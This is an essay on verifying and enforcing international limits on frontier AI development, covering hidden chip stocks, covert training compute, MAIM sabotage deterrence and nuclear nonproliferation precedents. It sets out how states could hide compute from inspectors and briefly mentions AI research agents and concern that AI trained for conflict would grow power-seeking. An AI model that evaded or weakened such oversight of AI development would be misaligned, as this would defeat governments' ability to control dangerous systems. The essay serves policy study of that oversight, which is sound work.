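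The largest difference between a secret AI project and a secret nuclear one may be that AI models can be copied, unlike enriched uranium. Anyone can download a Chinese model that is only months behind the American frontier, and a spy might steal a better one. A secret AI project could therefore start from work that others had paid for.

Taiwan and Libya made their largest concessions after outsiders found their hidden nuclear work, and there is no obvious reason why a government caught with a secret data center would behave differently. But the nuclear record is a poor guide to how long a secret AI project would take, or how long an attack would delay it.

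### How many chips could stay hidden

A researcher at MIRI has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under an agreement like the institute's draft, but stressed that nobody knows the real number. Some states might set chips aside before the agreement began, and others might pool hardware that was not made for AI. The researcher expects the total to shrink as chips break with use and inspectors find more of them, but knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

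Other estimates fall in or near this range. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China monitor each other's chips. The forecasters think the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so the untraced 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips.

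Koopmanschap and Barten's own figure is higher. Public information links 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could contain at most that many chips, and probably far fewer, since many of the untraced chips surely belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has identified.

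The MIRI range is not too pessimistic, because Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China already exceeds the top of that range. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would help find those chips, unless it was hiding them itself.

Finding chips by looking for buildings works only for large sites. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They say inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. These figures rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

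For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. They warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. Most of the verification methods they studied need years of development before use.

If inspectors track every new chip, states can hide only the chips they held back at the start, including any they rushed to buy beforehand.

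### What the hidden chips could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Large training runs get only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips runs at a third of its peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 8.64 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

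The result scales with the number of chips.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 days | 50 weeks |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 hours | 5 weeks |
| 500,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 hours | 1 week |

The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations would therefore not constrain even the smallest of these projects. The draft assumes that a hidden cluster runs three times as fast as this, which would cut the times to a third.

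In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes Anthropic's data on how its models have improved.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He added that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

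Kaplan's statement, combined with the table, suggests that the covert penalty is less reliable than hoped. A project with 100,000 hidden chips could match the training computation of most 2026 Claude models in about five weeks, and one with 10,000 could do so in under a year. Forum users drew this conclusion within a day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and another user thought a pause could not last as long as the AI Futures Project had assumed.

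Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, was less alarmed. The claim covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest, Fable and Mythos, may have needed more than 10²⁶. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in models of that size, it will be some time before a small hidden cluster can produce them. But even if the strongest model took 3 × 10²⁶, 100,000 chips could do about that much computation in 100 days.

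### Why matching a training run is not enough

The figure of 10²⁶ operations covers only the training of a model. A developer also needs a great deal of computing to work out how to train it, because researchers test ideas on smaller models and many of the ideas fail. A hidden project with 100,000 chips that used four-fifths of them for such experiments would have about 6 × 10²⁵ operations left for the model itself. A project that copied published methods could use less computing on experiments, but it would trail other developers, and under a strict agreement there would soon be none ahead of it to copy.

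*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress in algorithms as dependent on investment in compute, so the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute. In this model, a hidden project that could not buy more chips would fall far behind the recent trend. The model excludes by assumption the case that worries people most, in which AI quickly improves its own software without extra chips.

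There is also evidence that good ideas need little hardware. A study of the algorithmic advances in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that the original experiments for about two-thirds of them used less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, and that about two-thirds took fewer than 10²² operations. These are the two limits below which the MIRI draft would impose no restrictions. Chip controls by themselves would have hindered only about a third of the advances.

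That probably understates the need for chips, because someone still has to check that an idea works in a large model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many advances help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A project with a few hundred chips could easily discard such a method as useless. A project with 100,000 chips could test it at close to full size, so this part of the penalty falls mostly on small projects.

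### Key researchers, informers and AI agents

If researchers can develop new ideas with few chips, controls have to cover the researchers themselves. The MIRI researcher guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current pace. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 500 people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that banned research has stopped, some aimed at secret projects, but the methods are mostly untried.

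Anyone who knows about a secret project can reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programs could work even if developers split their training among small clusters that are hard to detect by satellite. Iranian exiles exposed the Natanz nuclear site, and Taiwan's nuclear weapons program ended after Colonel Chang defected.

The chance that someone reveals a secret project rises with the number of insiders. If each one has a 0.5 percent chance of talking in any given year, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of 500 insiders talks within a year is 92 percent. With 50 insiders it is 22 percent, rising to 71 percent over five years. The 0.5 percent is an invented figure, and a brutal government might push the real one much lower.

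AI agents threaten both protections because they can do part of a researcher's work and will not defect. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff get 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours they work. In June, the agents were still doing less work than the staff.

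The agents have not yet replaced the researchers. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and judge the results, and that people had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, according to Fortune (2026). Overall progress has also sped up less than engineering. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments still have to wait for chips. Estimates like this go out of date quickly.

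A hidden project could replace some of the people it lacks with AI agents, but the agents would take computing from its training runs and experiments, making its chip shortage worse. Help Net Security reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most each use more than $7,000 worth a day at list prices.

### Whether the penalty is large enough to deter

How much secrecy would hinder an AI project depends on the project's goal. It would be a small hindrance to a state that wants its own version of a 2026 model. With 100,000 hidden chips and published methods, the state might finish within a year, and the main obstacle would be getting the chips. Enforcement threats are unlikely to deter such a project unless inspectors find most of the chips when the agreement begins.

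Reaching superintelligence in secret looks much harder. The AI Futures Project calculated that a state using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a runaway improvement in AI that gave it a decisive advantage. In one version of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The monitored projects would therefore have about 200 times as much computing power for research.

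A long project is easier to deter because other states get more chances to find it. If they have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each year, they will catch a one-year project 10 percent of the time and a ten-year project 65 percent of the time. With the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, a penalty of 55 would deter the ten-year project, while deterring the one-year project would take a penalty of 250. The covert penalty helps deterrence mostly by making the project take longer.

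The estimate of a decade is probably too long now. The forecasters made it months before Kaplan's statement, which suggests that strong models need less computing power than outsiders thought and that algorithms are improving faster. The estimate also depends on what a state already has when the agreement starts. The same forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If it does, and a state keeps a copy, its secret project would start with AI to do the work of the researchers it would otherwise have lacked.

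How far a hidden project falls behind also depends on the type of agreement. In the AI Futures Project's plan, the monitored companies keep advancing, so a hidden project stays far behind them. The MIRI draft would stop everyone else, so a hidden project could take the lead even if it moved slowly. A halt therefore needs better detection than a managed slowdown does, or harsher threats if better detection isn't possible.

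A hidden project loses computing power as its chips fail, but better algorithms let it do more with the chips it has left. If a tenth of its chips fail each year, it still gains ground as long as its algorithms improve by more than about 11 percent a year. Algorithms have recently improved by about 200 percent a year, according to the estimate used in the MIRI draft. Even at a third of that pace, which is what the MIRI researcher expects without the top 500 people, the same training would need about 30 percent less computing each year. After five years, a project that started with 10,000 chips and lost a tenth of them annually could complete in 100 days a training run that would take about 10²⁶ operations with today's algorithms.

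A research ban would have to work very well to keep the covert penalty from shrinking. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips does. Threats are therefore likely to deter secret projects best in the first years of an agreement, and an agreement that starts later will have fewer of those years.

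## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage, and the objections

Under the MIRI draft, governments must sign a treaty before anyone can punish a violator. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading AI powers can deter each other without one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a nuclear attack.

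### The argument for MAIM

The argument has five steps:

- A state that built superintelligence alone would threaten every other state's survival. If it controlled the system, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, the system could destroy everyone.
- Rivals can discover such a project through espionage.
- Rivals can disrupt it, because it would depend on huge data centers that nobody can yet defend against the fastest missiles.
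- They would rather disrupt it than accept domination or extinction.
- Every state expects this, so none of them tries.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how great powers will behave, not recommending attacks. Governments would only have to recognize the position they are in, without negotiating anything.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year, and a lead of a few months could become decisive.

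Proponents of deterrence by sabotage don't expect the standoff to stay stable by itself. They say governments should make clear in advance how they would escalate, from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and finally military strikes, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centers far from cities, let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, and agree not to fortify the data centers, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

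AI systems could do part of the inspections and report only whether a site complies. If governments trusted such systems, this would remove much of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which inspectors learn things that help an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

### How much states fear a rival's lead

Critics doubt that being first would matter so much. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, expects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one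 country control over the others. The political scientist James Fearon contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND. As Rendall and colleagues summarize his view, he thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

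Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that the gap between the two countries is small now, but argue that automated research could widen it very quickly. They also note that most leading AI companies are planning for this.

The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve once it does its own research, which remains unsettled. But MAIM depends on governments believing that AI could give a country a decisive advantage, whether or not it could. Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese officials think this way. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals'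 technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low, so they need little persuading to do the same with AI. This is a good reason to expect espionage, but a weaker reason to expect a president to order an attack on a nuclear power's data centers.

### Whether rivals could see a bid coming

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers the response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, other states must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is.

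Abecassis thinks automated AI research fails as a red line because it comes so late. A state that waited until a rival's AI was already improving itself might have very little time to react. The line is also blurry, because models that get better at programming in general also get better at AI research, whether or not their developers intend it. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from a distance, when even its developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do and often improve it after training.

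A state could also approach the threshold for sabotage in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one set of research tasks between March and October 2026, and it would be hard to pick a date when a rival should have objected.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

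The power grid is not a close comparison, though, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated research could take place in the same building as last year's research, on the same chips, and look much the same from outside. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues make the related point in their October 2026 paper that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles by satellite, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead.

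Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is only believable if the state can see whether its rival has crossed the red line, and it needs the inspections to see that. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail over unrelated assets, which the rival would have strong reason to resist.

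### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not end them, because a developer can usually restart from an earlier saved version of its model. In the tabletop exercises on AI races that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. No sabotage in those exercises, including military strikes, halted AI development. These were only a few games, but nobody has better evidence about AI.

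In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubted that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and might start a war by mistake. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country may be deterred from carrying out its threat of sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

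Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without being certain to succeed. A rival that raced anyway would still have to spend time and money protecting itself, and it might avoid the riskiest methods, such as full automation, if those were the most likely to provoke an attack.

Delaney put rough numbers on the question, taking China as the state that threatens and the United States as the one that races:

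| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same figures give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States doesn't back down. The estimates are only one person's judgment, but they imply that for every three times the scheme works as intended, there would be about two in which the sabotage happens and the race continues.

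### How the threat could drive projects into hiding

A state that expects sabotage has a reason to bury its data centers, spread its chips over many sites or hide the work altogether. Each of these would make it harder for rivals to monitor what the state is doing, which MAIM requires them to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a possible outcome in which a government knows its rival has started hiding frontier projects, wrongly concludes that one of them is in a particular data center, and fires missiles at it.

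Hendrycks and colleagues consider burying data centers impractical. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. It would be difficult to cool and nearly impossible to expand, and rivals could interfere during construction.

This is a reasonable answer for the largest sites in the next few years, but it is less convincing for smaller ones. A government can disperse chips much faster than it can build underground sites, and by the earlier estimates a hidden cluster could match the training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large data centers to matter less over time as algorithms and methods for training across many sites improve. They conclude that MAIM could slow AI for a while but not stop it.

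The worked example from the theory section shows why sabotage in particular encourages hiding. In that example, hiding halves the chance of success to 30 percent, and other states find only a quarter of covert projects. If the only penalty is sabotage, which stops some share of the projects they find, the state does better by hiding when sabotage works more than about 57 percent of the time. Even if sabotage always worked, the covert project would be worth 22.5 points, compared with 5 for complying, and the state would comply only if other states found more than five-sixths of covert projects.

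A large enough sanction can leave a cheater worse off than if it had never tried, but sabotage alone only takes away what the cheater was trying to gain. The RAND critics made the same objection without the arithmetic, arguing that giving up an AI program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. To deter more strongly, a state would have to threaten other things its rival values, which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate.

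In the example, sabotage would still cut the chance that the state builds the system from 60 percent to 22.5 percent, though a system built in secret could be more dangerous.

Several strategists who reject MAIM recommend hiding instead. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack and deliberately make its progress difficult to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack.

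This objection is serious. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM would keep both sides exposed to one. But Mazarr also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI. If both countries took this advice, each would try to monitor the other while trying to avoid being monitored itself.

Delaney shows that MAIM and racing call for conflicting security policies. Someone who favors MAIM should want the United States to build data centers in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that China can see what is happening and won't need missiles. Someone who prefers that the United States race should want hardened data centers and training spread across many sites. An undecided government will probably choose protection, because its companies also want to keep thieves out.

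Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening would at least be informative, because a state that refused inspections and fortified its data centers would confirm its hostile intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures. Their argument works only if peaceful states don't harden. A state that merely feared a mistaken attack would have the same reason to protect its data centers as one that planned to dominate the world, so its rivals could mistake fear for ambition, as the spiral model describes.

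The strongest reply from MAIM's defenders is that states would hide and race anyway. They say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence, including poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs. Rendall and colleagues agree that racing itself encourages secrecy. If governments were certain to run secret projects anyway, the threat of sabotage would do little extra harm.

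AI development is still fairly open, however. Rendall and colleagues see in it neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers still move between leading companies and countries. Chinese developers also still release many of their best models for anyone to download. A government guarding against sabotage would probably stop much of this. As of the end of 2026, a public threat of sabotage could therefore make AI development more secret than it would otherwise be, at least for a few years.

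### How a first attack could turn a commercial race into a military one

Private companies do most frontier AI development, mainly to sell products. Delaney expects the American government to take a larger role if China starts sabotaging American projects. Soldiers might then guard the data centers, and the government might classify the research and restrict foreign scientists. Development might also depend less on profit, since a national security program can continue at a loss that would ruin a company.

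An American attack on a Chinese laboratory could provoke the race that Rendall and colleagues warn of, because it would be about the most persuasive evidence China could get that a race was under way. An attack meant to slow one project might make China determined to finish it. The closest historical parallel is Iraq after the Osirak raid.

A government might also find it hard to back down in public. Most people would see the saboteur as the aggressor because, as Wildeford and Delaney put it, training an AI model is currently normal business and firing missiles at a data center is not. Wildeford and Delaney also expect some American politicians to call any negotiated slowdown a surrender to blackmail. The survey experiments on the East China Sea suggest that an attack that killed staff would make backing down much harder.

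Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to gain total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defense. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but the early attacks would happen before it did.

They also expect early, limited sabotage to warn the target where the line is before anything worse happens. But in the same essay they argue that MAIM does not depend on the target knowing who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless. These arguments are in tension. A target that mistakes covert sabotage for a technical fault gets no warning, and one that identifies the attacker gets the warning but also comes to see the attacker as an enemy. Sending a private message along with the secret act might avoid both problems, much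 as American officials privately warned South Korea and Taiwan. But those officials threatened to withhold help, and the United States had not attacked either country.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the milder options may also disappear. As projects become more valuable, governments and companies will protect them better against spies and cyberattacks, possibly with AI doing much of the defensive work. If quiet interference stopped working, only missiles would be left. They also worry that states in such a standoff would train AI systems to fight each other, which would encourage the power-seeking tendencies that make AI hard to control.

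The tabletop exercises are somewhat reassuring because players absorbed a lot of covert sabotage without going to war. But they also kept building AI, contrary to the restraint that MAIM predicts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell whether deterrence or such a race is riskier.

### Sabotage by one rival and penalties under an agreed rule

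The MIRI draft also allows members to sabotage or attack a project as a last resort. Such an attack would do the same damage to a data center as one made without an agreement, but the owner would have had a rule to follow beforehand.

| | MAIM without any agreement | Penalties under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Whatever a rival finds threatening enough | Training above 10²⁴ operations, undeclared clusters and certain research |
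| Who decides | The rival alone | Members, with a procedure for disputes |
| What evidence there is | The rival's secret intelligence | Inspections of declared sites, as well as intelligence |
| How to avoid punishment | Guess where the line is and stay well short of it | Stay within the limits and admit inspectors |

A rival state is not a neutral judge of whether an AI project is dangerous. China and the United States would each benefit from delaying the other's projects, even if those projects were safe. A state that sabotaged its competitor while continuing to build its own systems would look like a cheat, whatever it said about safety. Delaney expects such sabotage to provoke American escalation, and thinks Washington would more readily accept a joint slowdown. Under an agreement, the states punishing a violation would be bound by the same limits as the violator.

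The target's chance of avoiding punishment by complying may matter even more. In the worked example, no penalty deterred a state that was equally likely to be punished whether or not it complied. MAIM without clear limits comes close to this, because a state that stopped at what it thought was a safe point could not be sure that its rival agreed. A numerical limit and a record of inspections would give a compliant state evidence of its innocence, though mistakes would still be possible.

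Agreements take years to negotiate, and states can delay enforcement by arguing over procedure. Intelligence services that caught a violator might refuse to reveal how they did it. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary pauses because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and they think states would break treaties not backed by the threat of force.

Abecassis also wants threats, but would attach them to things that are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. A state would then cross the line long before it had a dangerous system, leaving more time for responses milder than an attack. The drawback is that some useful AI would be given up too. MIRI's draft agreement, published seven months later, took much the same approach. It is also one of the few detailed answers to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who had found hardly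 any concrete proposals for enforcing AI limits on major powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to an agreement of this kind. They think states will not accept serious verification without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability could be one. Their list of measures already includes inspections and joint off-switches, which would let several governments disable a project together. Both camps therefore want verified limits backed by force, but they disagree about whether the threats should come before the rules. If the threats come first, the first sabotage will hit states that have broken no agreement, and those states may then be less willing to open their data centers to inspection.

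Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China could each block surprise inspections at home, so even with the treaty in force, a dispute between them could depend on spying and the threat of sabotage. A smaller country would face something much closer to an agreed penalty, because Washington and Beijing could act together without needing to fear its retaliation.

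## Assurances and rewards for those who comply

An agreed rule makes clear how a state can avoid punishment, but the state also has to believe that the other members will leave it alone if it complies. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about all threats in 1966. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes "And if you stop I won't," because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

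Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, who quote Schelling's example in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), think scholars have neglected its second half. The United States can hurt almost any country and often does, so its threats are easy to believe, yet its targets regularly refuse to give in. Cebul and colleagues argue that this is because power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so. A state that would easily win a war risks little by making a second demand after the target has accepted the first. The target may resist the first demand because it expects the second. A strong state can offset this problem with a reputation for restraint, earned by leaving others alone once they have complied.

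### An experiment on promises

In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues tested the idea on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region and whether China had kept a 2020 deal to divide another island chain with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

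The table shows how much each fact moved the average answer. The first two questions had five-point scales and the third a four-point scale.

| | China has the stronger forces | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would act if the United States refused | +0.40 | No clear change |
| Belief that China would hold back if the United States conceded | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to refuse the demand | −0.18 | −0.29 |

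China's record of keeping one deal weakened resistance at least as much as military superiority did, without making its threat less believable. Greater power still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. But the typical participant gave China only an even chance of acting, so the threat could still become much more believable. Cebul and colleagues suspect that extra power could backfire against a target that already believes the threat, but they did not test this, and they surveyed citizens instead of officials. Their suspicion, if correct, matters for AI because a small country facing a joint threat from Washington and Beijing would hardly doubt the two powers' strength.

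### How a sincere government can punish a state that complied

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the same trade-off the "assurance dilemma." *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) focuses less on governments that never meant to keep their promises than on how honest ones can end up breaking theirs.

A government that threatens a penalty may have tied several demands to it, so a target that meets one demand can still expect punishment over the others. South Africa's white government refused to join the nonproliferation treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about nuclear weapons. Pauly recommends attaching a separate penalty to each demand. The threatening government may also lose control of its allies or its legislature, which can punish the target on their own, so it has to win them over or keep them out of the bargaining.

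A confession can also lead the threatening government to demand more, depending on what it reveals. In the 1990s, Iraq admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew, and it stopped making concessions when Saddam Hussein decided that nothing would get the sanctions lifted. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The threatening government can make confession safer by first showing the target what it already knows, as Britain and the United States did with Libya.

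Pauly studied South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran through archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam's meetings, and found that the countries tended to concede when assurances became more believable, more than when threats did. The evidence from private meetings is unusually good, but the study covers only four countries. The threatening side also often reduced its demands while reassuring the target, which Pauly accepts explains some of the success. Iran also cut back its weapons work in 2003, when nobody was trying to reassure it. Kydd and McManus conclude more modestly, from a formal model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, that threats are useful in most crises, while assurances are necessary only where war would follow without them.

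### Whether a reward is a penalty in reverse

In the roundtable that Saunders and colleagues published, Andrew Coe criticized Miller's book for arguing that inducements work less well than sanctions. Coe expects both to succeed when they are believable and large enough, because a penalty lowers the value of continuing a program and a reward raises the value of stopping. He thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both governments expected to get them whether or not they stopped. Miller replied that the book makes no such general claim. It credits inducements with a part in the Iran deal and suggests that a formal alliance might have persuaded Pakistan. The two disagree less than it first appears, and neither has measured how rewards and penalties work together.

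The earlier worked example supports Coe, but it also shows that rewards depend on good inspections as much as threats do. With a reward worth 15 points, the penalty needed to stop a state fell from 100 to 40, assuming that only a state that truly complied would get the reward. But a state with a hidden project also collects the reward until it is caught. If others catch a quarter of hidden projects, the reward lowers the necessary penalty only to 85, the same effect as adding 15 points to the penalty. The state also switches from an open project to a hidden one at a penalty of 25 instead of 40, because an open project forfeits the reward. If others caught half of hidden projects, the state would never hide, and it would comply at any penalty above 40.

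Successful rewards also cost a government more than successful threats, because it has to pay the reward every year but doesn't have to carry out the threat.

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2020) uses data on all the states that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity. It records the political, military and economic rewards and the economic and military punishments that each state received, and finds that these outside incentives help explain which programs ended. According to a Naval Postgraduate School notice for a talk on the book, rewards and sanctions can be most effective when the threat of force remains. This fits the cases of South Korea and Libya. But governments probably offer the best rewards to states that already seem willing to stop, which would make rewards look more effective than they are.

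### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the nonproliferation treaty. The crisis ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, which had each side move in steps so that neither had to trust the other very far. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants. In return, the United States would arrange for it to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and fuel oil until the first was finished. KEDO, a consortium founded by the United States, South Korea and Japan, handled the reactors and the oil. North Korea did not have to let inspectors examine its past plutonium work until much of the reactor project was complete, and it had until the second reactor was finished to dismantle its own plants.

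The table follows the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* and a report by the Congressional Research Service (2002).

| Promise | Position in late 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium plants | Frozen for eight years, with inspectors present |
| North Korea seals its used reactor fuel and later ships it out | Sealed by April 2000, still in the country |
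| North Korea opens its past work to full inspection | Not yet due |
| 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | Supplied, at a cost that rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million a year |
| First power reactor by 2003 | First concrete poured in August 2002, completion expected well after 2010 |
| Normal trade and diplomatic relations | Some sanctions eased in 2000, no ambassadors exchanged |

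The American diplomat Thomas Hubbard said in 2003 that without the deal, North Korea might have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. That is a high estimate, but the freeze clearly kept a lot of plutonium out of bombs. Manyin (2005), in *U.S. Assistance to North Korea*, puts total American aid since 1995 at over $1 billion, about 40 percent of it energy aid through KEDO. That energy aid, roughly $400 million, seems a low price for eight years without new plutonium.

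Then American intelligence found that North Korea was seeking equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to the bomb. American officials confronted the North Koreans in October 2002, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments in December. By January North Korea had announced that it would restart its plants, expelled the inspectors and declared that it was leaving the treaty. John Bolton, then a State Department official, later called the discovery "the hammer I had been looking for" to break the agreement. KEDO abandoned the reactors in May 2006, a few months before North Korea's first nuclear test.

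Both sides had reason to complain. North Korea was collecting oil while it worked on a secret program, like the hidden project in the worked example. Washington was years late with the reactors, and in 2002 President Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil". Nobody outside Pyongyang knows whether North Korea started enrichment because the benefits were late or would have cheated anyway.

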